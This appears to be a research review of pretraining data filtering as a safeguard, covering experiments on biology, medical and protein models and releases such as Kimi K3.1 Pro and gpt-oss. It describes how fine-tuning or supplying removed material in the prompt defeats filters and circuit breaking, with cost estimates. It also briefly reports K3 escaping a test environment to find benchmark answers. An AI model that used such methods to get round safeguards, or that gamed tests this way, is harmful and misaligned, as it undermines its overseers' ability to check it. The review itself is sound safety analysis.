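| General tests, average | 56% | 56% | 58% |

Filtering brought the cloze scores down to about chance, but the multiple-choice scores stayed well above it. This may be partly because models can often guess an answer from its form. On the original biology test, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. Three other models answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly without seeing the question. O'Brien and colleagues moved these into a separate group, shown in the third row, but the remaining questions may contain subtler clues.

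Lack of practice with the multiple-choice format doesn't explain the filtered models' lower scores. After training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice questions about other subjects, the unfiltered model and a filtered one both improved by about two points, so the gap between them remained.

The unfiltered model had little knowledge of the subject, with a cloze score 11 points above chance, while OLMo 2 7B, a public model of similar size, scored 18 points above. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can remove a modest amount of knowledge, which is easier than keeping the subject out of a capable model.

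Chen and colleagues also started from a low score. Accuracy on their weapons test fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a drop of 2.9 percentage points. They describe this as a 33% relative reduction because they count only performance above chance:

1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 1 − 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

About two thirds of the measured knowledge remained. The filter caused no significant loss on the harmless tests, and a stricter threshold would have removed more.

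Rathi and Radford also tested the written answers of their largest models, which have 1.8 billion parameters. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering made their free-form answers to common health questions about ten times less correct. When asked how adults usually get botulism, a kind of food poisoning, one model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media.

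### The compute slowdown

For their largest models, Rathi and Radford calculated a "compute slowdown" of more than 7,000-fold with token removal, compared with about 30-fold with document filtering.

To calculate it, they trained unfiltered models of different sizes and recorded how their error on medical text fell as training compute increased. The results roughly followed a power law, L ∝ C^(−α), where L is the error, C is the compute and α sets how quickly the error falls. They then used this curve to find how much compute an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered model's error:

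slowdown = compute used for the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical error

The largest model with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute.

Under a power law, a 7,000-fold slowdown in compute can correspond to a modest increase in error. If the exponent α were 0.05, the error would be about 56% higher. The slowdown is also a poor measure of the resources an attacker needs, because an attacker can fine-tune the model on medical text without repeating its pretraining.

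The 7,000-fold figure is also uncertain, because it seems to depend on extending the curve well below the smallest model that Rathi and Radford trained. That model had 61 million parameters. If compute grew with the square of model size, as is usual for this kind of training, the largest model used about 900 times as much compute as the smallest.

Filtering became more effective as models grew, and this trend is better supported than the figure. Roland and colleagues found the same trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that a small model gets better at predicting medical text mainly by learning how language works in general, which any text can teach it. A larger model has already learned this, so more of its improvement comes from medical facts that a filter can withhold.

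### Reconstructing what is missing

Even if a filter removes every document that states a fact, the remaining documents may still imply it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can put such clues together. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict the distances between well-known cities and other cities, such as Paris, whose names had been replaced with meaningless ones like "City 50337". The model received about 5,000 examples for each renamed city. None of them revealed which city it was, and the known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away. When asked which city a name stood for, the model answered correctly 56% of the time, without writing out any reasoning and with none of the examples in its prompt.

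In other tasks, models worked out how biased a coin was from individual flips and identified a mathematical function from pairs of inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted, which suggests that the ability grows as models improve.

These conditions made the problem much easier than it would be in a filtered corpus. Each hidden city had its own label and thousands of relevant examples, with nothing irrelevant mixed in. Even so, the models often failed on more complicated functions. Treutlein and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the models of the time were unlikely to make the much harder inferences that would matter for safety, but current models are far more capable than GPT-4.

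The filtering experiments offer more direct evidence, and it counts against reconstruction in models of up to a few billion parameters. The models trained by O'Brien and colleagues did not score above chance on the cloze test, as they should have if they had reconstructed much of the missing biology. Filtering also became more effective as models got larger, when it should have become less effective if larger models were much better at filling the gaps.

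Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a subject from the few passages that a filter misses. Similarly, OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on English documents, but it picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in them.

A capable model could also work out a missing fact by reasoning when asked. The cloze test cannot detect this because it measures only the probability the model assigns to each answer. Filtering is therefore likely to work best for facts that nobody could derive, such as which mutation appeared in a particular experiment. It gives less protection when the answer follows from general principles the model has still learned.

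### Is filtering too blunt?

Rathi and Radford call filtering "a blunt instrument". Their classifier identifies text about medicine, but the developer wants to remove text that makes a model better at medicine. The classifier may therefore remove medical text that barely improves this ability and keep text on other subjects that improves it a lot. An alternative would be to estimate how much each passage contributes to the unwanted ability and remove the most influential ones. Chen and colleagues also suggest this, but neither group tried it.

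Filtering also weakens a model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but not in other sciences or the humanities. When Shilov and colleagues removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science from Wikipedia along with biology, their model learned less biology but also did worse on those related subjects. More precise methods reduce this loss. A developer with enough compute can also filter aggressively and train a larger model, which learns more from the harmless text that remains.

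Another worry is that a model trained without data on a subject may not recognise when it should refuse to discuss it. Maini and colleagues found a similar problem with harmful text in general. Rathi and Radford tested for it by training their models to refuse health questions but answer ordinary ones. The model with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered the ordinary ones. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford think token removal helps because the model only has to detect unfamiliar words, whereas toxic language consists of words that also appear in other contexts in the training data. The model with token removal was worse at telling areas of medicine apart, so a developer would find it harder to set different rules for each.

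There is still little evidence on side effects. Shilov and colleagues, and Roland and colleagues, measured only prediction error, and neither showed that the separation lasts through post-training. Short tests of general knowledge may also miss damage to abilities that a model uses over many steps. Roland and colleagues add that if an unwanted capability overlaps substantially with useful ones, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly with any method. A classifier can tell most medical vocabulary from biological vocabulary even though the fields overlap, but it could not identify planning by its vocabulary.

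## How much does it take to undo a filter?

Four research groups have measured how much additional training it takes to restore what a filter kept out of a model. Where they give enough detail to estimate the cost, the computing comes to less than $200.

Filters still outlast most safeguards that developers add after pretraining, so restoring absent knowledge does seem to take more training than restoring hidden knowledge, though neither takes much. The case for filtering therefore depends heavily on how hard it is for an attacker to find suitable training data.

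### The 10,000-step attack

O'Brien and colleagues tried to undo their biology filter by training models on the 24,453 papers from WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), the benchmark that also supplied their test questions. Each run trained on the papers twice, for a total of 305 million tokens over about 10,000 steps. They did four runs on each model, two updating all the weights and two training only low-rank adapters, and averaged the results.

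The papers were unusually useful to the attacker because they included some that the benchmark's makers had used to write the questions. The filtered models improved during the attack but still finished well below the unfiltered model. These results are averages, so a single run could have done better, and a real attacker would keep the best one. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that a different attack might recover more than theirs did.

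The attack was tiny compared with pretraining. The model had learned from 550 billion tokens, so 305 million is about 0.055% of the original amount. A common rule of thumb gives the compute C for training a model with N parameters on D tokens. It allows six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to change the weights:

C ≈ 6ND = 6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹

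This is about 13 exaFLOPs, where one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run would cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues reported 17 hours on two H200 chips, which Maiwald and colleagues take as the total for all four runs. On that basis, they put a run that updates every weight at close to 10 chip-hours and assume a price of $5 per chip-hour.

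The arithmetic fits their reading. This kind of chip can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second, and at a third of that speed, 13 exaFLOPs take roughly 10 hours. If a single run instead took 17 hours, the chips ran at only a tenth of their top speed, and the run would have cost $170. Pretraining the model took more than 15,000 chip-hours.

However, Maiwald and colleagues also say the attack recovered the lost performance, when it recovered only part of it. The experiment ended after $50 of training, so nobody knows how much more the model would have needed to catch up. Doubling the length of the attack would have added only another $50.

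### Attacks on medical filters

Rathi and Radford attacked their medical filters by fine-tuning the filtered models on articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. They counted how many tokens each model needed before it could predict unseen medical text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. For each model, they used the attack settings that needed the fewest tokens.

They compared the filters with RMU, an unlearning method, applied to an unfiltered model. For models with 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens as undoing RMU, loss masking took 3 times as many, and token removal took 13 times as many. Before fine-tuning, RMU had looked like the strongest safeguard because the model it was applied to had a much higher error on medical text than any of the filtered models. Most of that error disappeared almost as soon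 as fine-tuning began.

Glarou and Jaggi ran the same kind of attack and reported how many tokens it took. On their largest model, which has 1.03 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took 100,000 tokens, or two to three updates of about 41,000 tokens each. Undoing token filtering took 230,000 tokens.

Adding their suppression steps to the document filter raised the number to 2.09 million tokens, or about 50 updates. That is a twentyfold increase for about 2% more pretraining compute. An attack of that size would still take less than a minute on one H100 chip and cost about four cents. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that all these budgets are small in absolute terms.

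Rathi and Radford found RMU easier to undo than document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi instead applied RMU to a model already trained on filtered data, and undoing both safeguards took about one and a half times as many tokens as undoing filtering alone.

The advantage of token filtering over document filtering also differs between the studies. It is nearly ninefold in the first and about twofold in the second. This may be partly because Glarou and Jaggi used a much stricter document filter, which caught 99% of the medical documents. The studies also used different model sizes and training methods.

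Glarou and Jaggi isolated the effect of timing by training a filtered 521-million-parameter model against the same medical documents either throughout pretraining or after it. When they did this after pretraining, an attacker needed only about 5% more tokens to undo the filtering than with the filter alone. When they did it throughout pretraining, the attacker needed 13.5 times as many. This is good evidence that an early intervention can be more durable than the same intervention at the end.

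Another comparison confirms that a high error before an attack does not make a model harder to restore. Training software keeps a running record of past updates and uses it to calculate the next one. Glarou and Jaggi normally kept separate records for ordinary training and suppression. When they used a shared record in their smallest model, its error on medical text rose by 10.99 instead of 0.47, but the model took no more fine-tuning to restore.

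### Attacks on protein models

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein language models, which process chains of amino acids instead of sentences and learn by predicting amino acids that researchers have hidden. Biologists use these models to design proteins and predict the effects of mutations. Developers usually publish the weights, and some have left viral data out of the training set as a precaution.

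The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on 315 billion tokens each. They filtered the data in several ways, the strictest of which removed all viral proteins and any others that closely resembled them. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral proteins, but about as good as the unfiltered ones at predicting other proteins. In the two largest sizes, filtering also made the models worse at judging how mutations affect viral proteins.

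Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viral proteins. Models of every size caught up with their unfiltered counterparts at predicting viral sequences. The 3-billion-parameter model needed between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs to catch up, which is 12 to 20 hours on an H100 and costs $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. The range is wide because the researchers tested this model at only four points during fine-tuning. Its average score for judging mutations recovered sooner, after 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs, or about $16 to $24. Scores on some individual mutation tests remained slightly below the unfiltered model's.

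The headline figure may overstate the compute needed to recover the most dangerous abilities. In the models with 650 million parameters, recovery was slowest for viruses that infect bacteria and unclassified viruses, at 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs. Recovery took 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs for pathogens on official biosecurity lists. For influenza A and other viruses that infect humans, the models had already recovered by the first test, after at most 0.6 exaFLOPs.

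The attack did little lasting damage. In models of the same size, the error on non-viral proteins rose less than a tenth as much as the error on viral proteins fell. After the researchers trained the recovered 3-billion-parameter model and the unfiltered one on laboratory measurements of mutations, the two performed almost identically on held-out viral tests.

### Why the budgets differ so much

The table compares the attacks with absolute figures. The compute for the first three is calculated with the six-operations rule, and the number of tokens for the protein model is calculated from the length of the attack on it.

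| Safeguard | Parameters | Attack tokens | Share of pretraining tokens | Compute (exaFLOPs) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology filter | 6.9 billion | 305 million | 0.055% | 13 | Stayed below the unfiltered model on test questions |
| Medical document filter | 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.0005% | 0.0006 | Caught up on medical text |
| Medical filter with suppression | 1.03 billion | 2.09 million | 0.010% | 0.013 | Caught up on medical text |
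| Viral protein filter | 3 billion | 0.8–1.3 billion | 0.25–0.42% | 14–24 | Caught up on viral proteins |

The model trained with the biology filter still hadn't caught up after O'Brien and colleagues trained it on 305 million more tokens, whereas the model trained with the medical document filter caught up after 0.10 million. The first number is about 3,000 times the second, but it is only a lower bound on the training needed to undo the biology filter.

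The medical model also had an easier standard to meet to catch up. It had to predict medical text, and a few dozen papers may be enough to learn its common vocabulary and style, though they cannot teach most of the facts in a medical exam.

Glarou and Jaggi checked this by testing their filtered models on medical questions as soon as the models had caught up with the unfiltered ones on medical text. In the filtered model with 521 million parameters, the error on those questions was 1.54 higher than in the unfiltered model, compared with 1.37 higher before the attack. The attack had restored the model's fluency in medical prose without improving its answers. So 0.10 million tokens is not enough to restore medical knowledge, and the number needed is unknown.

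In the model with suppression, the same error fell from 5.33 above the unfiltered model's to 2.32 above it, so this model still had less knowledge than the one with filtering alone. The difference persisted when Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning their largest model for 16 million tokens. At the end, the version with suppression still did worse on medical questions, but no worse than the model with token filtering.

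The unfiltered models that an attacker had to match also differed. The one in the biology experiment was trained on 550 billion tokens, including a midtraining stage in which almost a third of the text was academic, while the one in the medical experiment was trained on about 21 billion. An attacker had much less to recover in the medical experiment, where document filtering had raised the error on PubMed text by only 0.21.

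The protein models are harder to explain. Like the medical models, they only had to catch up on prediction, yet they needed about 10,000 times as many tokens. Protein sequences may have less in common with each other than medical articles do. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses, the damage was mostly limited to those families, which suggests that a model has to learn each family separately. The researchers also tested most models only once every 131 million tokens, so they could not have detected a recovery as fast as the medical one. But infrequent testing does not explain the result for the largest model, which still lagged behind after about 800 million tokens.

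Counting steps would make the comparison even less reliable, because the amount of text in a step varies. O'Brien and colleagues list ten earlier studies that tried to bring out dangerous biology knowledge by fine-tuning. The longest of those attacks ran for 3,000 steps with one example in each. Others ran for 500 steps with up to 128 examples in each, or for 1,000 steps with up to 64. O'Brien and colleagues' own attack ran for at least three times as many steps as any of these, but processed only about two and a half times as many examples as the one that used the most.

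### Does durability rise with model size?

Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to recover the filtered capability. Maiwald and colleagues measured the share in pretraining tokens and found that it grew with model size, which they note contradicts the earlier result.

Much of the conflict comes from the amount of text each group used to train its models. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text, as developers usually do, so the share would have fallen even if the attack had stayed the same length. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model 315 billion tokens.

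In Glarou and Jaggi's results, how much it takes to undo a filter depends heavily on the unit of measurement. The table compares their smallest model (113 million parameters) with their largest (1.03 billion).

| | Document filtering | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens to undo, smallest model | 0.13 million | 0.39 million |
| Tokens to undo, largest model | 0.10 million | 2.09 million |
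| Change in tokens | Down by about a quarter | Up fivefold |
| Change in share of pretraining tokens | Down to about a twelfth | Down by about 40% |
| Change in compute | Up about sevenfold | Up almost fiftyfold |

Both safeguards became weaker as the models grew when measured by the share of pretraining needed to undo them, but stronger when measured by compute, which determines the attacker's hardware costs. The number of tokens matters most if suitable data is scarce, and by that measure suppression became stronger while filtering became slightly weaker.

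In the protein models, the number of tokens needed to undo the filter rose at first, from about 300 million for the model with 150 million parameters to about one billion for the one with 650 million. It may then have levelled off, since the largest model needed between 0.8 and 1.3 billion. Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to need less data because they learn more from each step. The larger models did learn faster, but filtering had also set them back more. Attacking the largest model still took at least three times as much compute as attacking the next largest, because a bigger model uses more compute per token.

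In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the unlearning method RMU weakened faster than filtering did as models got larger. Filtering's advantage over this kind of unlearning may therefore be greater in large models than in the small ones researchers can afford to train.

Maiwald and colleagues think that the cost of undoing a filter could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. By a rough calculation, fine-tuning a model with one trillion parameters on 305 million tokens would take about 1,800 exaFLOPs, or $6,000 under their assumptions about speed and price. That would deter a casual user, but the cost would probably have to be much higher to deter a professional team. Nobody has run such an attack on a filtered model of that size, and it might need far more or far less data.

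### Is data the real obstacle?

O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be a bigger obstacle than computing. They note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost $200,000, and infer that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help to assemble similar training material. On those figures, the data would cost hundreds of times as much as the computing.

They add that hazardous material could be harder to assemble than the WMDP papers, which the makers chose for research as fairly harmless stand-ins. An attacker would have to recognise which documents are correct and useful, and one who wants a model's help with biology may not have that expertise.

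However, the $200,000 is a rough guide to an attacker's costs. It includes writing test questions, which an attacker does not need, and material on other subjects, such as computer security. The biology papers come from PubMed, so an attacker's main expense would be selecting them. A developer's filter does much the same job, since a classifier that can find documents to remove can also find documents to train on. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to release the documents their filter had removed.

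Only one person has to select the data, because others can easily copy the finished dataset. Researchers can already apply to download the WMDP papers. Scarcity therefore protects a model only until someone shares a good collection.

Data is barely an obstacle to undoing a filter on a protein model, because public databases hold most of the relevant sequences and record which organism each comes from. Maiwald and colleagues therefore left the cost of finding data out of their estimate, though they caution that this omission may not be reasonable for other kinds of model.

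They also found that an attacker can recover part of an ability without any of the missing data. They fine-tuned the filtered 3-billion-parameter model only on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, data the filter would have allowed. This closed 63% of the original gap in judging mutations in viral proteins, and 33% on a second set of tests less similar to the training data. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered model still did worse.

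Maiwald and colleagues also found that a model learned little about one family of viruses from the others, so restricting the sequences of a few dangerous families could keep models from learning about those families. They find this encouraging, and suggest controlling access to dangerous data or to the models themselves as well as filtering.

The bottleneck argument is plausible for specialised knowledge that few people can identify and nobody has collected, but weak where the data is public and already labelled. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship between the effort put into a dataset and its value to an attacker is poorly understood. The most direct test would have been to repeat their attack with papers that were easier to collect or less carefully chosen, but they did not do this.

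### Putting the knowledge in the prompt

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of WMDP papers. They asked for questions that experts could answer from memory and that other people would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The closed-book version of the test gave a model only the question, and the open-book version added the abstract.

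When given the abstract, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one. They lacked facts about the subject but could still understand text about it, so a filtered model with a search tool could look up much of what it had never learned.

Models with circuit breaking struggled to answer even with the abstract, so circuit breaking covers a gap that filtering leaves. Models with both safeguards resisted more kinds of attack than models with either one alone. They held up better when the attacker put 16 solved questions in the prompt or directly changed the model's activations. The activation changes had worked surprisingly well on filtered models in the multiple-choice test, but they did not help in the cloze test, where the model cannot compare the options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the changes improved the model's guessing rather than uncovering any knowledge.

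No defence worked against fine-tuning followed by the open-book test. Models with filtering, circuit breaking or both could all use the abstracts to answer. Fine-tuning disabled the circuit breaking, and the abstracts supplied the facts that filtering had removed. Combining the two defences therefore helps only against an attacker who uses one method at a time.

The open-book test was easier than a real project. The model was given the right abstract and had to answer a single question about it, whereas somebody developing a weapon would have to find many documents and combine them. But a more capable model could do more of the finding and combining.

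In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues argued that search tools are little cause for worry, because a person with access to such a tool can read the documents directly and the model adds little. They also noted that a closed model's ability to use information in its prompt can be useful, because the developer could give trusted users a database of sensitive material and keep it from everyone else.

### O'Brien's change of view

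By autumn 2026, O'Brien had concluded that filtering alone is not enough to make open-weight models safe. His own experiments had shown that attackers can get around it by fine-tuning a model on the missing material or putting that material in the prompt. He worried that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution, and that his work had given too favourable an impression of it. He now thought the paper should have concentrated on how an attacker could defeat filtering rather than on what filtering could achieve.

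O'Brien also changed his mind about search tools. The earlier argument assumed a chatbot that answers questions and leaves the work to the user, but by 2026 AI agents were doing the work. O'Brien can program, but agents that run his experiments around the clock still help him a great deal. By the same reasoning, an agent could seriously help somebody who already has the right documents.

He thinks a robust safeguard would have to prevent a model from learning the dangerous subject even when an attacker fine-tunes the model, and from reasoning about the subject when the material is in the prompt. He believes this will take new science because scaling up known techniques won't be enough. He expects that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will fail as models become more capable, so he wants developers of open-weight models to invest in the new research immediately.

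## What have filtered models released by companies shown?

Filtering of pretraining data is common in commercial models, according to Maiwald and colleagues, but few developers have published measurements of its effects. Four releases offer some evidence. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, removed material on cyberattacks while training the language model Kimi K3.1 Pro, and OpenAI removed material on weapons from the data for gpt-oss. ESM3-open, a protein model, and Evo 2, a DNA model, were trained on data that excluded many viruses.

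| Model | Material removed | Compared with | Fine-tuned to restore the skill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyberattack material, in midtraining and reinforcement learning | A version trained without the filter | No public test |
| gpt-oss | Weapons material, in pretraining | Other open and closed models | Yes, by OpenAI |
| ESM3-open | Viral proteins, in pretraining | Its own results on non-viral proteins | No public test |
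| Evo 2 | Genomes of many viruses, in pretraining | The same model before fine-tuning | Yes, by outside researchers |

### What Moonshot filtered

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the closest commercial case to withholding an agentic skill. Moonshot wanted to limit the model's ability to write exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. Writing one takes many steps of reading code, trying something and correcting errors. Moonshot launched the model in October 2026, and anyone could download it by early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

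On Kimi's website, Moonshot describes the model as a post-trained version of its predecessor, Kimi K3, with substantially more computing for post-training. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as post-training increased. The company traced this to security content in the general midtraining data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed both and kept ordinary coding tasks.

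AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) says that Moonshot removed the data from the "training corpus", which could mean it filtered the pretraining data too. Maier's account is more specific and says that Moonshot filtered only the later stages, so this was probably not pretraining filtering of the kind used in the biology experiments. The filtered version may still have learned from some of the security data if Moonshot built it from a finished K3 that had already been trained on that data. Filtering works much less well when it starts partway through pretraining, so a filter this late would probably have a modest effect.

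### How much difference the filter made

Moonshot measured the effect with an internal test of exploit development. The tasks reproduce real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the programming platform Node.js and the mail server Exim. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. To pass, it must run code of its own choosing in an isolated environment and retrieve a hidden string. Antipov (2026), in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*, notes that the model had three attempts at each task and no strict time limit. Its score therefore doesn't measure the share of ordinary programs it could break into.

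Without the filter, K3.1 Pro solved 90.5% of the tasks. The released version solved 81% and K3 solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The filter therefore prevented about a sixth of the gain the model would otherwise have made over K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points).

Allowing three attempts makes the filter's effect look slightly smaller. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, then

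share of tasks solved = 1 − (1 − p)³

and scores of 90.5% and 81% would correspond to success on 54% and 43% of single attempts.

The test may also have been too small to measure the filter's effect reliably. Moonshot reported a score of 85.7% for V4.1-Flash, an open model from its rival DeepSeek. All four scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (19, 17, 7 and 18). If the test had 21 tasks, the filter lowered the model's score by two tasks, which could easily be chance. The test could instead have had a larger multiple of 21 tasks, which would make the result more reliable. Either way, chance is unlikely to explain the rise from K3's score to 81%.

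Moonshot told users that it did not want its open weights to push the limits of cyber capability, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The filter lowered the model's score on this test from slightly above that of DeepSeek's model to slightly below it. An attacker who wanted the lost capability could download DeepSeek's model instead.

### Why the filtered skill still rose

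The score rose from 33% to 81% even though Moonshot had removed material that taught hacking directly, which counts against the proposal to withhold agentic skills. According to Antipov, Moonshot says that a model that gets better at programming, finding bugs and carrying out long sequences of actions also gets better at hacking.

A small gain in general reliability can have a large effect on a long task. Suppose an exploit takes 20 steps, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it. If the model gets each step right with probability r, its chance of success is

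P(success) = r²⁰

The model must get 94.7% of steps right to succeed a third of the time, and 99% right to succeed 81% of the time. Training that taught nothing about security could therefore produce the whole rise in success by reducing mistakes to about a fifth of their previous rate.

Another of Moonshot's results fits this explanation less well. On Kimi's internal test of long-horizon coding, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2%, only about five points more than K3. A large general improvement on long tasks should have raised that score by more, although the two tests may differ too much to compare.

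Security material left in the data could also explain part of the rise. Moonshot kept ordinary debugging tasks, and understanding why a memory error crashes a program is much of what someone needs to write an exploit. The filter may also have missed more explicit security material.

Another possibility is that K3 was unusually weak at hacking for a model with its general skills. For NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and US government testers gave K3 tasks that included turning a known flaw into a working exploit. K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

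The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the gap may come from K3's training data. Michael Kratsios, a US government science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's model Fable. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with attacks, so those outputs would include plenty of programming and agent work but little hacking. If the accusation is true, K3's training data was in effect filtered by accident, and later training made up for much of what the model had missed.

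K3 also already had considerable skills, which more training might have taught it to combine. Irregular, a security company, found in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that K3 solved several difficult technical tasks and was particularly good at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack.

Another possibility is that K3.1 Pro cheated. Constantin writes that in August 2026, K3 escaped from a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online. There is no evidence that K3.1 Pro did anything similar, but the test was internal, so outsiders cannot check.

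Moonshot trained both versions of K3.1 Pro by the same recipe, so comparing them isolates the effect of the security data. To isolate the effect of general agentic training, Moonshot would also have to train a version on the filtered data with much less reinforcement learning and compare it with the released model. K3 is a poor substitute for that version because its training may have included security material.

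### Since the weights came out

Before the release, Antipov wrote that nobody knew how hard it would be to restore the capabilities Moonshot had tried to weaken. A month after the weights came out, no public test appears to have shown how hard it is. Refusals may not be much of an obstacle, since NIST reported that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits.

Fine-tuning K3.1 Pro would require more hardware than the biology experiments did. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them for each token. Even at one byte per parameter, the weights would fill the memory of about 20 H200 chips. Training on 305 million tokens, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their biology models, would take roughly 190 exaFLOPs, counting only the parameters used for each token. This would cost about $750 at the speed and price Maiwald and colleagues assumed for the biology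 attack.

The real cost would probably be higher, because models this large are harder to train efficiently. An attacker who used reinforcement learning would also have to pay for the model's practice attempts. A security company could probably still afford it, but a casual user might not have the equipment or skill.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. It had filtered their pretraining data to remove material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, focusing on hazardous biology. It reused the filters from its closed model GPT-4o.

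In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) then tested how dangerous an attacker with OpenAI's own training methods could make gpt-oss. They trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests and tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into deliberately insecure software to find a hidden string.

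In both subjects, the fine-tuned model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" level of risk. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models of the time, but it did not substantially advance what open models could do. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

The test is more demanding than fine-tuning on a fixed set of papers, because the model could practise on tasks and look up missing facts. But comparisons with other models cannot show how much the filter removed or how much of that the fine-tuning restored. Gpt-oss might have fallen short of o3 because of the filter, or because it would have been a weaker model even without it.

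OpenAI and Moonshot both justified releasing their models partly by comparing them with models that were already available. Under this standard, the limit rises as other models improve, so a company could justify releasing a model in 2026 that would have been far above the limit in 2025, even if filtering has become no more effective.

### Models of proteins and DNA

The company EvolutionaryScale excluded a large set of viral proteins from the training data of ESM3-open. According to Maiwald and colleagues, this made the model substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, with little loss on other proteins. The non-profit Arc Institute led the development of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Its training data left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi.

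Black and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned Evo 2 on genomes from 110 viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting unseen viral sequences. It also outperformed a version fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria, so extra training on viruses in general does not explain the improvement.

The researchers also tested whether the model could identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape the immune system, although the fine-tuning data included no sequences from that virus. The model scored 0.6, where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The result is weak, but it suggests that the model could apply some of what it had learned to a new virus.

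Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filter. A score of 0.6 could therefore mean that nearly all of a weak ability was recovered, or only a small part of a strong one. They don't have this problem with their own protein models, because each had an unfiltered counterpart.

Filtered models released by companies show that removing a broad category of data can have a narrow effect. For the largest of these models, Maiwald and colleagues compared predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, using a correlation on which 1 means perfect agreement. Removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the average correlation for viruses by 0.124. The correlation fell by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. A developer that reports only what it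 removed, or only an average effect, could mislead readers about which risks have fallen.

### One restored copy is enough

Tse and colleagues pointed out that one team can publish an altered model for everyone else. Once someone has restored a skill and released the model, others don't have to repeat the work, so it isn't enough for filtering to deter most attackers.

The person who shares the copy need not have bad intentions. A security company might restore a model's exploit skills to test its clients' software, and a virologist might restore its knowledge of viruses to study vaccines. The more useful a skill is, the more people have a legitimate reason to restore it, so planning, which most business customers want, would be especially hard to withhold.

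One reply is that delay still matters because it gives defenders time to repair flaws in their software. Somebody has to restore the withheld capabilities in each new model, although they can reuse the training data. Moonshot made a similar argument when it said cyber capability should spread gradually. Another reply is that the restored copy may be worse than an unfiltered model would have been.

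A simple calculation shows when these replies are strong. Suppose misuse would otherwise happen at a steady rate, and an equally capable unfiltered model becomes available after L months. The filter prevents misuse for the first T months, and the restored copy's lower quality then prevents a fraction q of it. Over the whole period, the share of misuse prevented is

T/L + q(1 − T/L)

If restoring the skill takes two months, the restored copy's lower quality prevents 10% of later misuse, and an unfiltered rival arrives after six months, then the filter prevents 40% of the misuse that would have happened in those six months. If somebody restores the skill in a week and the copy is only 1% less useful, the filter prevents about 5%.

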